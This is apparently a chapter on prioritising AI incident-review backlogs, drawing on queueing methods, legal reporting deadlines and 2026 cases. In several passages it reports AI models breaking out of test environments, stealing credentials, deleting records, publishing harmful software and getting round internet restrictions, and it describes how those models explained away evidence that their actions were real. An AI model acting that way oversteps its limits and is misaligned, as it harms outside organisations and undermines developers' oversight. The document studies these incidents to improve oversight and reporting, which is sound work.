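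Evidence can also be lost when notice is slow. According to the TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia had kept its logs for that long, it would have had a week left to copy them when OpenAI's email arrived, and two days left when it confirmed the security hole.

### When a limit passes

If an agent's test environment is shut for review and the time limit for first assessment passes before anyone has looked at it, the environment can either stay shut until someone does or start up again. When a team hasn't chosen a default, the environment usually starts up again, because people are waiting to use it and nobody has told them not to.

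The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both defaults. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people may normally start 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. When the company later applies to sell the drug, the FDA has a target date for its decision, but the drug stays off the market if the agency misses it. The difference makes sense because far more people take a drug once it is on sale than in an early trial, where doctors closely watch a small number of volunteers.

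A rough version of the same reasoning works for incidents. If $p$ is the probability that the activity is dangerous, $H$ the harm it would then do per day and $C$ the daily cost of keeping it stopped, the activity should stay stopped as long as

$$pH > C$$

If there is a one in ten chance that agents in the environment can reach outside systems, where they would do 1,000 points of harm a day, the expected harm is 100 points a day. The environment should then stay shut down unless the shutdown itself does more than 100 points of harm a day. For a finished test whose agents no longer run anywhere, $H$ is close to zero and there is nothing to stop, so an expired time limit should only escalate the case to a manager.

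The two defaults also put pressure on different people. If an unreviewed activity may continue, its owners gain from the backlog. In the invented team's surge, 1,680 hours of cases would be unread by day 10, and most of the activities behind them would resume without anyone deciding that they should. If an unreviewed activity must stay stopped, its owners have a reason to help the reviewers, by supplying logs or lending staff, but also to hurry them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its target date were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

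A sensible rule is therefore to keep an activity stopped if it could do severe harm, and otherwise to let it continue only if a named manager takes responsibility for it in writing until a fixed date. Either way, the software should not close the case automatically when time runs out.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA attached a similar default to its list of flaws that attackers already use. Under the directive it issued in November 2021, federal agencies had two weeks to repair flaws with identification numbers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones, and CISA could set a shorter period. Each entry on the list gives the deadline that applies. In July 2025, for example, CISA gave agencies one day to repair a flaw in Citrix's networking products. The period starts when CISA adds the flaw to the list, so an agency can't gain time by noticing it late. If no repair exists, CISA usually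 tells agencies to stop using the product, which makes delay inconvenient for them.

OpenAI allows itself more time to publish its models' misbehaviour when a case is more complex. The company announced its time limits on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, it aims to publish a case within 6 business days if the facts are ready and within 12 if the case needs a minor investigation, but complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed limit. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting third parties go on the slow track, so the cases that matter most to outsiders have no deadline.

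Publishing those cases later makes sense, because describing a vulnerability before the victim has fixed it would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a private message to the victim, which should have its own, much shorter time limit.

### Working in order of deadline

Once every case has a deadline, the obvious approach is to review whichever is due soonest, which is called earliest-deadline-first. For a single reviewer with a fixed list of cases, this order meets every deadline if any order can.

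The proof resembles the one for the c-mu rule. Suppose some order meets every deadline, but a case due on Friday comes just before one due on Wednesday. If the reviewer swaps them, the Wednesday case finishes earlier. The Friday case now finishes when the Wednesday case used to, which was by Wednesday, so it is still on time. Repeating such swaps puts the cases in deadline order without making any late.

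The guarantee doesn't cover a list that no order can finish on time. Suppose one reviewer has three cases that need 4, 3 and 3 hours and are due at hours 3, 5 and 8. In deadline order they finish at hours 4, 7 and 10, all late. The first case could not have met its deadline in any order, because it needs 4 hours and is due at hour 3. If the reviewer leaves it out, the other two finish at hours 3 and 6, both on time.

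A method J. Michael Moore published in 1968 maximises the number of cases a single reviewer can finish on time. The reviewer adds cases to a schedule in deadline order, keeping a running total of the hours. Whenever the case just added would finish late, the reviewer drops the longest case in the schedule. In the example, this removes the 4-hour case immediately and keeps the other two.

If the reviewer returns to the dropped case at the end, it finishes at hour 10, seven hours late, whereas in deadline order no case is more than two hours late. Moore's method also ignores severity. The longest cases in the invented team's queue are the A cases, at four hours each, so a manager who used the method to meet more deadlines would postpone reviewing the break-ins. The team should set aside time for severe cases first and apply the method only to the rest. If an A case can't be finished within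 its limit, the head of review should hear about it when the case arrives, while there is still time to split the work between two reviewers or contain the activity.

Deadline order does even worse in a long surge. If every case has the same three-day limit, deadline order is the same as order of arrival. At 240 cases a day, the team misses its first deadline on day 5. From then on, it works only on cases that are already late, while newer cases miss their deadlines waiting. It finishes 720 cases in the ten days, but only about 310 of them on time.

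If the team had worked only on cases that could still meet their limit, all 720 would have been on time. The same number of cases would remain unfinished either way, so this is an improvement only if the team chooses well which cases to leave.

### Raising priority with age

A case starves when it is never reviewed because more urgent ones keep arriving. The reserved hours described earlier ensure that the team reads some low-ranked cases, but they don't guarantee that it will read any particular one. Ageing, a method software engineers use to share a processor between programs, raises each case's score while it waits, so that every case eventually gets a turn.

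Suppose each case starts with a score equal to its delay cost per review hour and gains one point a day. An A case starts at 50 and a C case at 2, so after 48 days the C case ranks level with a newly arrived A case. Both gain points at the same rate, so no A case that arrives later can overtake the C case. Only the finite number of cases that arrive within those 48 days can go ahead of it, so a team that can keep up with arrivals in the long run will reach it. In a lasting overload, every case still waits longer and longer, but the same kind of case no longer waits forever.

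Faster ageing gets C cases opened sooner but can delay new A cases. If cases gain one point for each day they wait, the invented team opens its first C case on day 20 instead of day 29, and every A case still goes straight to the front. At ten points a day, the team opens its first C case on day 4, but old cases then rank above new ones, and an A case that arrives at the end of the surge waits more than 11 days.

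A cap prevents this. If ageing can never lift a case above the starting score of an A case, the team always deals with break-ins first. During the surge, break-ins take 40 of the team's 72 daily hours, which leaves 32 for the older cases. Older cases would get no time only if A cases filled the whole day.

### England's four-hour target

The longest-running test of a time limit on urgent work is probably in English emergency departments. From 2004 the government expected hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the share to 95% in 2010.

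Hospitals responded partly by timing patients' departures around the four-hour limit. In *Time Patients Spend in the Emergency Department*, Mason, Weber and colleagues (2012) studied 15 departments and found that the share of patients who left in the last 20 minutes before the limit rose from about 5% in 2003 to more than 8% in 2006. Medical need does not explain why more patients would leave just before the limit, so staff must have been rushing some patients out and perhaps letting others wait until their time was nearly up.

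The bunching showed that the target distorted care, as critics said, but patients still seem to have benefited. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) fitted a smooth curve to waiting times well away from four hours to estimate what would have happened without a target, then compared the curve with the actual spike. For the patients affected, the target shortened waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths within 30 days by about 14%. Hospitals also admitted more patients and spent more. The researchers compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, probably saved the lives.

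The estimate depends on the shape of the curve used, and a 14% fall from 20 minutes is surprisingly large. Still, a review team shouldn't abolish a time limit merely because cases bunch just before it. It should check whether the cases that reviewers closed in the last hour before the limit turn out worse than the others.

Once a patient has waited more than four hours, shortening the rest of the wait doesn't improve the hospital's figures. This matters because England as a whole has missed the 95% standard since 2015. Jones, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Delays to Patient Admission from the Emergency Department and All-Cause 30-Day Mortality*, studied more than five million admissions and estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. Their data can't fully separate the effect of waiting from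 the effect of crowding in the hospital. The finding is still a good reason for incident review to have a second, later time limit, and for reports to include how overdue cases are as well as how many missed the limit.

### Limits set by law

A team can adjust its own time limits during a surge, but not those set by law. The table covers four sets of rules written for AI developers.

| Rules | Whom they bind | When they apply | Time limit |
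|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | With the high-risk duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who signed it | The duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
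| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models that are built or used in New York | From January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that a safety incident occurred |

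The time limits in Article 73 are maximums. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did.

None of these texts lists a backlog as an excuse for late reporting. The EU code does let a developer add similar incidents to its report on the first one, provided it meets the deadline for the first. A backlog can also delay a report without breaking the rules, since most of these deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. It is unclear whether a company is "aware" of an incident that its software flagged but nobody read about. New York's wording leaves the least room to argue that it isn't, and a team would be unwise to rely on that argument anywhere.

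Many incidents fall outside the rules. Gomez and colleagues point out that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. SB 53 also considers incidents one at a time, whereas DORA requires financial firms to add up incidents with the same root cause. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials considered the break-in at Hugging Face below the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI wants reporting to cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use.

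Reports under all four sets of rules go to public authorities, so a developer can meet every limit in the table without telling the organisation its model broke into. The White House addressed this gap in October 2026, though not with a law. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a task force that the president set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed the police tip and 20 visa applications that a model had submitted to the State Department, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

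According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the statement described notification as a duty, not an option, and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports. But it set no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it is unclear how anyone would check compliance. As of 17 October, the task force was still working out a reporting process and considering whether to make it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

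"Immediately" is a difficult standard for a team with thousands of unread flags. A developer that reported every flag as it arrived would send mostly false alarms, and one that waited for certainty would repeat what OpenAI did in Australia. A workable compromise is to start the time limit when the developer has good reason to think the event reached outsiders, provided that the first report doesn't have to be complete.

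### Incomplete first reports

Several of these rules allow for gaps in early reports. Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete report and complete it later. The EU code calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under SB 53, a developer can amend a report when it learns more.

A first report to an affected organisation can be short. It should give the time of the event, the system involved, whether the activity has stopped, what the recipient should do now and a telephone number. It should also list what the sender doesn't know yet and give the time of the next update. Reviewers can write this in half an hour, long before they reconstruct what the model did.

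The argument for waiting is that an early report may be wrong. OpenAI explained its four weeks of silence by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. False alarms do take up the recipient's time, and Services Australia might have given its inbox even less attention if developers had been sending it every unconfirmed flag.

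In this case, though, the wait didn't produce a correct report. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which describes the apology, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia.

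On 18 September, officials sent the responsible minister a briefing that repeated the mistaken assurance about credentials and called the incident "low impact". Stolen credentials may let an intruder back in after someone fixes the original vulnerability, so an agency should replace them the same day it learns of the theft. If OpenAI had written in mid-August that it was still checking whether the model had taken any credentials, the agency could have replaced them as a precaution four weeks earlier.

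OpenAI has since changed its position. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He promised immediate notice and regular updates. An update is most useful if it identifies the earlier statement it corrects, because people who relied on that statement may not reread the whole report.

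## Suspending work beyond the minimum

Once someone has stopped the activity and warned the people it affected, most of the investigation can usually wait. During a surge, a team can make time for urgent cases by suspending other duties, such as training and product work, or by doing less on each case.

Suspending other duties is safer for the cases, because each one still gets a full review, but people waiting for the other work have to wait longer. Suppose the invented team's reviewers, who normally spend six hours a day on cases, drop everything else and review for eight. The team then has 96 review hours a day instead of 72. That would cover a mild overload, but it is 144 hours short of what arrives each day in the surge. The team must therefore shorten investigations too, and some of those will reach wrong conclusions.

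In an effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But the effort overlooked the tests that outside partners ran for Anthropic, so it did little to reduce the risk from them. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in those tests.

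### What every case still gets

Minimal review is the least work a case must receive during a surge before the team may defer the rest. It is complete when all of these are true:

- someone has checked that the activity has stopped
- nobody, and no automatic process, can delete the logs and other evidence
- every notice that the law or the victim's safety requires has gone out
- the file contains a provisional severity and the reason for it
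- a named person owns the case and has a date for returning to it

The list leaves out the cause of the incident. A reviewer can cut off an agent's internet access without knowing why the agent used it, and finding out may take weeks.

The severity rating is provisional because the reviewer has seen only part of the evidence. Anyone on the team should be able to raise it, for example when a victim reports more damage or a second case turns out to have the same cause. Lowering it should require a fuller review, since a hurried reviewer can easily mistake missing evidence for a lack of harm.

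If the owner still has no time when the return date arrives, the head of review should set a new date in writing. A manager can then count how many cases the team has postponed two or three times.

Anthropic handled its fourth break-in roughly this way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up. A fault in the test software kept it running, and it broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. By the time Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September, the session was long over, the transcript was safe and the affected parties knew. Anthropic judged from a preliminary look that the incident was no worse than the other three and put off analysing it in depth. METR will investigate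 all four under an initial eight-week agreement, which gives the case an owner and a rough date for resuming work.

### What can wait and what cannot

A team can usually postpone root-cause analysis, full write-ups and routine reports such as monthly statistics, because this work will be almost as useful a month later. Root-cause analysis should go ahead if the cause is still producing new cases and looks quick to find, as with the setting that left the D accounts open.

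Preserving evidence can't wait, because nobody can undo a deletion. It also takes little time, since an engineer can switch off automatic deletion for every open case at once.

Sampling the reports that the first sort set aside is the team's main check on its sorting rules, and the team relies on those rules most during a surge. Sampling is tempting to drop because most of these reports are harmless. But if a sample exposes a bad rule on day 3, the team can fix it for the remaining seven days of the surge, rather than finding it afterwards and having to search everything it set aside.

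Legal notices, whose time limits the team can't change, have to go out on time too.

### Minimal review in the running example

The table shows what happens if the invented team gives each of its 240 daily cases a minimal review. The A cases are the most serious. As before, one two-hour fix deals with all of a day's D cases.

| Class | Cases a day | Full review, hours each | Minimal review, hours each | Minimal review, hours a day | Work deferred, hours a day |
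|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 0.5 | 15 | 45 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| D | 100 | 0.4 | one fix for all | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | | | 42 | 135 |

The minimal reviews take 42 hours in total, or three and a half hours for each of the twelve reviewers. If they do these first, by early afternoon someone will have looked at every case that arrived overnight. The team then has 30 hours left. It spends 25 of them finishing the A cases, which need another 2.5 hours each, and 5 on full reviews of randomly chosen reports that the first sort set aside.

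The team defers 135 hours of work a day, or 1,350 hours by the end of the ten-day surge. If it had handled cases in order of arrival, it would have fallen 1,680 hours behind. The difference comes from the fix for the D cases, which saves 38 hours a day, minus the 5 hours a day that sampling takes. Minimal review only changes which work is left over, so the backlog consists of half-finished minor cases instead of unopened cases of every kind.

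Is that better than finishing fewer cases? The best plan so far was to fix the D accounts, finish the A cases and spend the other 30 hours on 15 B cases, which removed 2,900 of the day's 3,400 points of delay cost. Under the new plan, the team removes 2,600 points by dealing with A and D, plus some share $f$ of the 800 points from B and C. It comes out ahead if

$$2{,}600 + 800f > 2{,}900$$

so minimal review has to remove more than three-eighths of the delay cost of the B and C cases. If an agent is still running, stopping it would probably remove most of the cost. If the B and C cases are finished tests with nothing left to stop and nobody to warn, minimal review may remove almost none, and the team would do better to preserve the logs in bulk and use the reviewers elsewhere.

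The plan also depends on reviewing each C case in six minutes. If that took 24 minutes, minimal review would use up all 72 hours and the team could not finish any A cases. Six minutes is realistic only if software has already copied the logs and filled in the basic fields.

Deferred work takes longer. A reviewer who returns to a case after two months has to read it again, and if that takes ten minutes, the 1,300 deferred B and C cases will need another 217 hours. Even without this rereading, 1,350 hours of work would take about 16 weeks at the team's usual 12 spare hours a day, which is longer than the 90 days organisations typically keep logs.

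The sample is also small: five one-hour reviews a day, or 50 over the surge. If none of the 50 is serious, up to about 6% of the discarded reports could still be serious. Fifty reviews are enough to expose a badly broken sort, but not to show that a good one is safe.

### Reports that drug companies could store

The FDA's deferral rules are unusually detailed. A drug company normally has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect to the agency. In a pandemic, many of the people who write these reports may be ill just as reports about new treatments increase.

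The FDA issued guidance for this problem in March 2020, and the law firm Covington (2020) described it at the time. The May 2020 version, *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Products and Dietary Supplements* (FDA, 2020), replaced 2012 rules that covered only influenza. The table lists the main categories in the May version.

| Report | If too many staff are absent |
|---|---|
| Any required report on a product the FDA has named as a special concern | Submit |
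| 15-day reports on approved drugs for the pandemic disease | Submit |
| 15-day reports on drugs approved in the past three years | Submit |
| 15-day reports on other approved drugs | Submit deaths, store other serious outcomes if necessary |
| Manufacturers' 30-day reports on medical devices | Submit deaths, store injuries and malfunctions if necessary |
| Periodic safety reports on approved drugs | Store if necessary |
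| Reports of serious events from dietary supplements | Store if necessary |

A company that stored a report still had to keep the information it received about the event. It also had to record which reports it had stored, document the pandemic and the staff shortage, and notify the FDA as soon as practicable. Once its reporting was back to normal, it had six months to submit the stored reports, starting with those that had the shortest deadlines. The relief did not apply to companies that could still report as usual.

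The FDA estimated that a company would need 50 hours to prepare its plan, and 8 hours to notify the agency and keep the records. The total of 58 hours is small compared with the invented team's 1,350 deferred hours.

The three-year rule is the part most worth copying. Companies could hold back reports of serious but non-fatal harm for older drugs, whose risks doctors know fairly well. They had to keep sending these reports for new drugs because the FDA uses them to learn what a drug does. An AI developer could similarly defer less work on incidents involving a newly released model. It could also copy the "special concern" category by suspending permission to defer an older model's cases when that model shows a worrying pattern.

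The guidance dates from the first months of the pandemic, so it can't show how well the rules worked. A stored report might have contained the first sign of a danger nobody was looking for.

### Operations that hospitals cancelled

Hospitals deferred work on a much larger scale in 2020, when they cancelled planned operations to free beds and staff and to avoid infecting patients. The COVIDSurg Collaborative, in *Elective surgery cancellations due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated how many operations hospitals would cancel. It asked surgeons what share they expected to cancel and used a statistical model to extend their answers to 190 countries.

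In a study led by University of Birmingham researchers, the best estimate was that 28.4 million operations, about 72% of those planned, would be cancelled or postponed over the worst 12 weeks of disruption. Each additional week would add 2.4 million (University of Birmingham, 2020).

The surgeons expected to protect the patients for whom delay was most dangerous by cancelling about 82% of operations for benign conditions but only 38% of those for cancer. Even so, 2.3 million cancer operations would have to wait. One of the researchers, quoted in Health24 (2020), warned that patients' conditions could worsen while they waited and that delays to cancer surgery could lead to unnecessary deaths.

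These are forecasts from the spring of 2020, so they do not measure how many operations hospitals actually cancelled or how many patients died as a result. The recovery time estimate is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Losing 72% of operations for 12 weeks leaves a backlog of 8.7 weeks of ordinary surgery. Hospitals working at 120% of normal volume would clear it in about 43 weeks, close to the study's median of 45.

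A deferred incident can also get worse. A security hole in another organisation's website may be harmless in the first week, but criminals may be using it by the sixth. The owner of such a case should have an early date for returning to it, even if it looked minor when it arrived. A finished test whose logs are safe can wait longer, because it will be much the same in three months.

### Flaws that NIST stopped analysing

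Companies expected to submit their stored reports eventually, and hospitals expected to perform the operations they had postponed. At the US National Vulnerability Database, by contrast, the extra work never stops arriving. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, runs the database, which lists publicly known security flaws. NIST analysts used to add details to every entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, so that other organisations could decide what to repair first.

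The analysts fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST (2026) reports that they completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But annual submissions had risen by 263% since 2020, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. This is a lasting overload by the definitions used here.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database. According to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*, its analysts now start with flaws on CISA's list of those already under attack, which they aim to finish within a day, and also prioritise flaws in critical software. NIST still lists other new flaws in the database but labels them "lowest priority". It moved all unfinished entries from before 1 March 2026 to a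 category called "Not Scheduled". None of those were on CISA's list, because the analysts had always handled listed flaws first.

NIST also no longer routinely scores a flaw that the submitting organisation has already scored. When someone changes an entry, analysts look at it again only if they know of a change that affects their analysis.

NIST's admission that it couldn't clear the NVD backlog was useful (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, 2026). A security team that sees "Not Scheduled" knows that it has to assess the flaw itself. Under the old policy, the team might have waited for a score that wasn't coming.

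NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and anyone can email to request an analysis, which it will schedule as resources allow. People will only request one for a flaw they already suspect is dangerous, so an incident team that copied this policy would still need to sample its lowest category at random to find serious incidents that nobody had recognised.

NIST's experience also shows the limits of return dates. If cases kept arriving faster than the invented team could review them, every return date it set would eventually slip. The team should then close some cases, label them unfinished, and set return dates only for cases it can realistically reopen.

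### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

A shortened investigation may be wrong as well as incomplete. Anthropic published its account of the first three break-ins on 30 July 2026, a week after it began searching its logs. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in what the model is inclined to do. Anthropic reasoned that the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise because it had told them they had no internet access, when a configuration error had in fact given them access.

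By 31 August Anthropic had identified two faults in the models in addition to the operational one. On 9 September it withdrew the July explanation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

The longer investigation included experiments that would have taken more than a week. Some concerned Mythos 5, the model that had published harmful software to a public library of Python code. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the log. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was seeing evidence of a real system in about 1% of its steps.

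The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, after adding stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. So a sincere belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain what it did.

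In the July account, Anthropic had also taken some comfort from the newest of the three models, which stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. But when researchers reran that model from points in its log, it kept attacking in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

The description of the damage also changed. In July Anthropic reported that a model called Opus 4.7 had taken login details from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. The September version adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

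Anthropic attributes the error partly to its wish to disclose the incidents promptly, which it says constrained the first analysis. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. The second reason seems more important. Anthropic had contacted the affected companies on 27 July, and none of them needed to know what the models believed to change their passwords. It could have published the same facts on 30 July and left the cause open. Outsiders also have reason to be wary of any early account that blames an operational failure, because that explanation is more comfortable for a company that sells the models.

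### Publishing early or waiting

If Anthropic had waited until September, it would not have published the wrong explanation, which stood for 32 days before the company began to revise it. But other developers would have learned of the break-ins 41 days later. In its July account, Anthropic urged them to search their own logs and identified unintended internet access on test machines, an error they could check for the same afternoon.

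More time would not have removed every mistake either. Anthropic corrected two details of the September assessment the day after publishing it. One was how long the harmful software had been available, which was less than an hour, not about 90 minutes. The estimate in the hurried July account, roughly one hour, was closer.

The main drawback of correcting later is that some people see only the first version. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reported the two faults in the models but, as its title suggests, led with the fourth break-in. Someone who skimmed the news could easily have missed that the explanation of the first three had changed.

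Whether to publish a statement early depends on what people will do if it is wrong. A false warning about stolen passwords wastes an afternoon of the recipient's time. If a developer wrongly says that its models were not really at fault, other developers may repair their test environments and leave the same fault in their own models. A developer should have strong evidence before publishing that kind of reassurance.

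If the first account leaves out the cause, readers may assume the worst or suspect that the company is hiding something. A better first account would list the explanations still under consideration and the work that would distinguish them. Anthropic did state in July that its post reflected its current understanding and might change, but such a general warning doesn't help readers much because it covers the dates and the explanation equally, when only the explanation was guesswork.

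The September explanation may also change, because it rests partly on Anthropic's own models grading the experiments. METR's investigation is meant to provide an outside check. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

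## Slowing the source and adding reviewers

Ranking or deferring cases only determines which ones wait. If the overload lasts, a manager must therefore reduce the number of cases arriving, close some before review is finished, or find more reviewers.

### Back-pressure and load shedding

Computer engineers have the same problem when a fast machine sends data to a slow one. Under TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, the receiving computer keeps reporting how much more data it can accept. When it can accept no more, the sender stops until the receiver catches up, a method engineers call back-pressure.

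Server operators use load shedding when they can't slow the senders, as when a million people open a ticket site at once. The server refuses some requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. If it accepted them all, it might spend most of its effort on requests whose senders had already given up, much as the invented team, working in deadline order, spent its surge on cases that were already late.

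Load shedding is riskier for incidents than for web requests. Someone whose request fails sees an error and can try again, but if a team discards a case, the people affected may never find out. An AI developer also has less need to discard cases, because it decides how many of its own tests and training runs to start and can cancel the least useful runs.

### Stop-work authority

In Toyota's car plants, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops unless they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have similarly required that anyone on a platform be able to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Only the person with final authority there can restart it.

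OpenAI described a rule of this kind on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. If OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement (Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top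 AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026)).

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that halts the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the technical delay, but someone still has to give the order, and the people on duty need to know they may do so without asking the run's owner.

### A speed limit set by review

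Back-pressure and stop-work authority together suggest a rule for incident review: an activity may run only as fast as the team can review its incidents. If a share $q$ of runs leads to a case, each case takes $h$ hours, and the team has $K$ hours a day for that activity, then

$$\text{runs per day} \le \frac{K}{q\,h}$$

Suppose the invented team can spend 60 hours a day reviewing cases from one kind of test, and 1.5% of runs produce a case that takes an hour to review. The team can then handle at most 4,000 runs a day. If the test's owners halve the failure rate, they can make 8,000 runs. If they instead cut each review to 40 minutes by supplying better logs, they can make 6,000. The limit gives people who want more runs a reason to make the reviewers' work easier.

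The team could also cap the number of unfinished cases from each source, which is closer to what TCP does and doesn't require estimating $q$ or $h$. If the cap is 50 and the team finishes 30 of that source's cases a day, the average wait is at most 1.7 days by Little's law. When the source reaches its cap, new runs wait. Flags from runs that have already started will keep arriving, so the cap should be lower than the number of unfinished cases the team could handle.

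Neither limit measures how dangerous a source is. A single escape may justify stopping a source even if it gives reviewers almost no work, and a source that produces thousands of harmless flags may only need a better screen.

OpenAI has adopted a coarser control. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also need structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Such a requirement can stop a dangerous run, but it doesn't limit the incidents from an approved run to what reviewers can handle.

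### What the two developers paused

The table lists six pauses in 2026. Most of the details come from the companies' own posts: Anthropic's post of 31 August, OpenAI's post of 18 August and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The last row concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Its source is Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

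| What the developer paused | Main reason given | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: changes to its training environments | Staff could not vet new environments fast enough | Changes, after about a month |
| Anthropic, summer: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | To improve containment and monitoring | Internal and external tests, by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | To improve containment and monitoring | Most training, by 31 August |
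| OpenAI, summer: two weeks of training on models meant for release, and longer for its largest planned run | To strengthen isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour | The largest run, on 28 August; some small experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | To close the gap in its network controls and test the repair | Training, on 1 October, but not of the model involved |
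| Anthropic, autumn: the start of pretraining for its next model | To protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour | Not started; planned for January 2027 |

Most of these pauses made time for new safeguards rather than for reviewers to catch up. Anthropic told Axios that its summer training pauses were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said its decision to delay pretraining was independent of any security incident.

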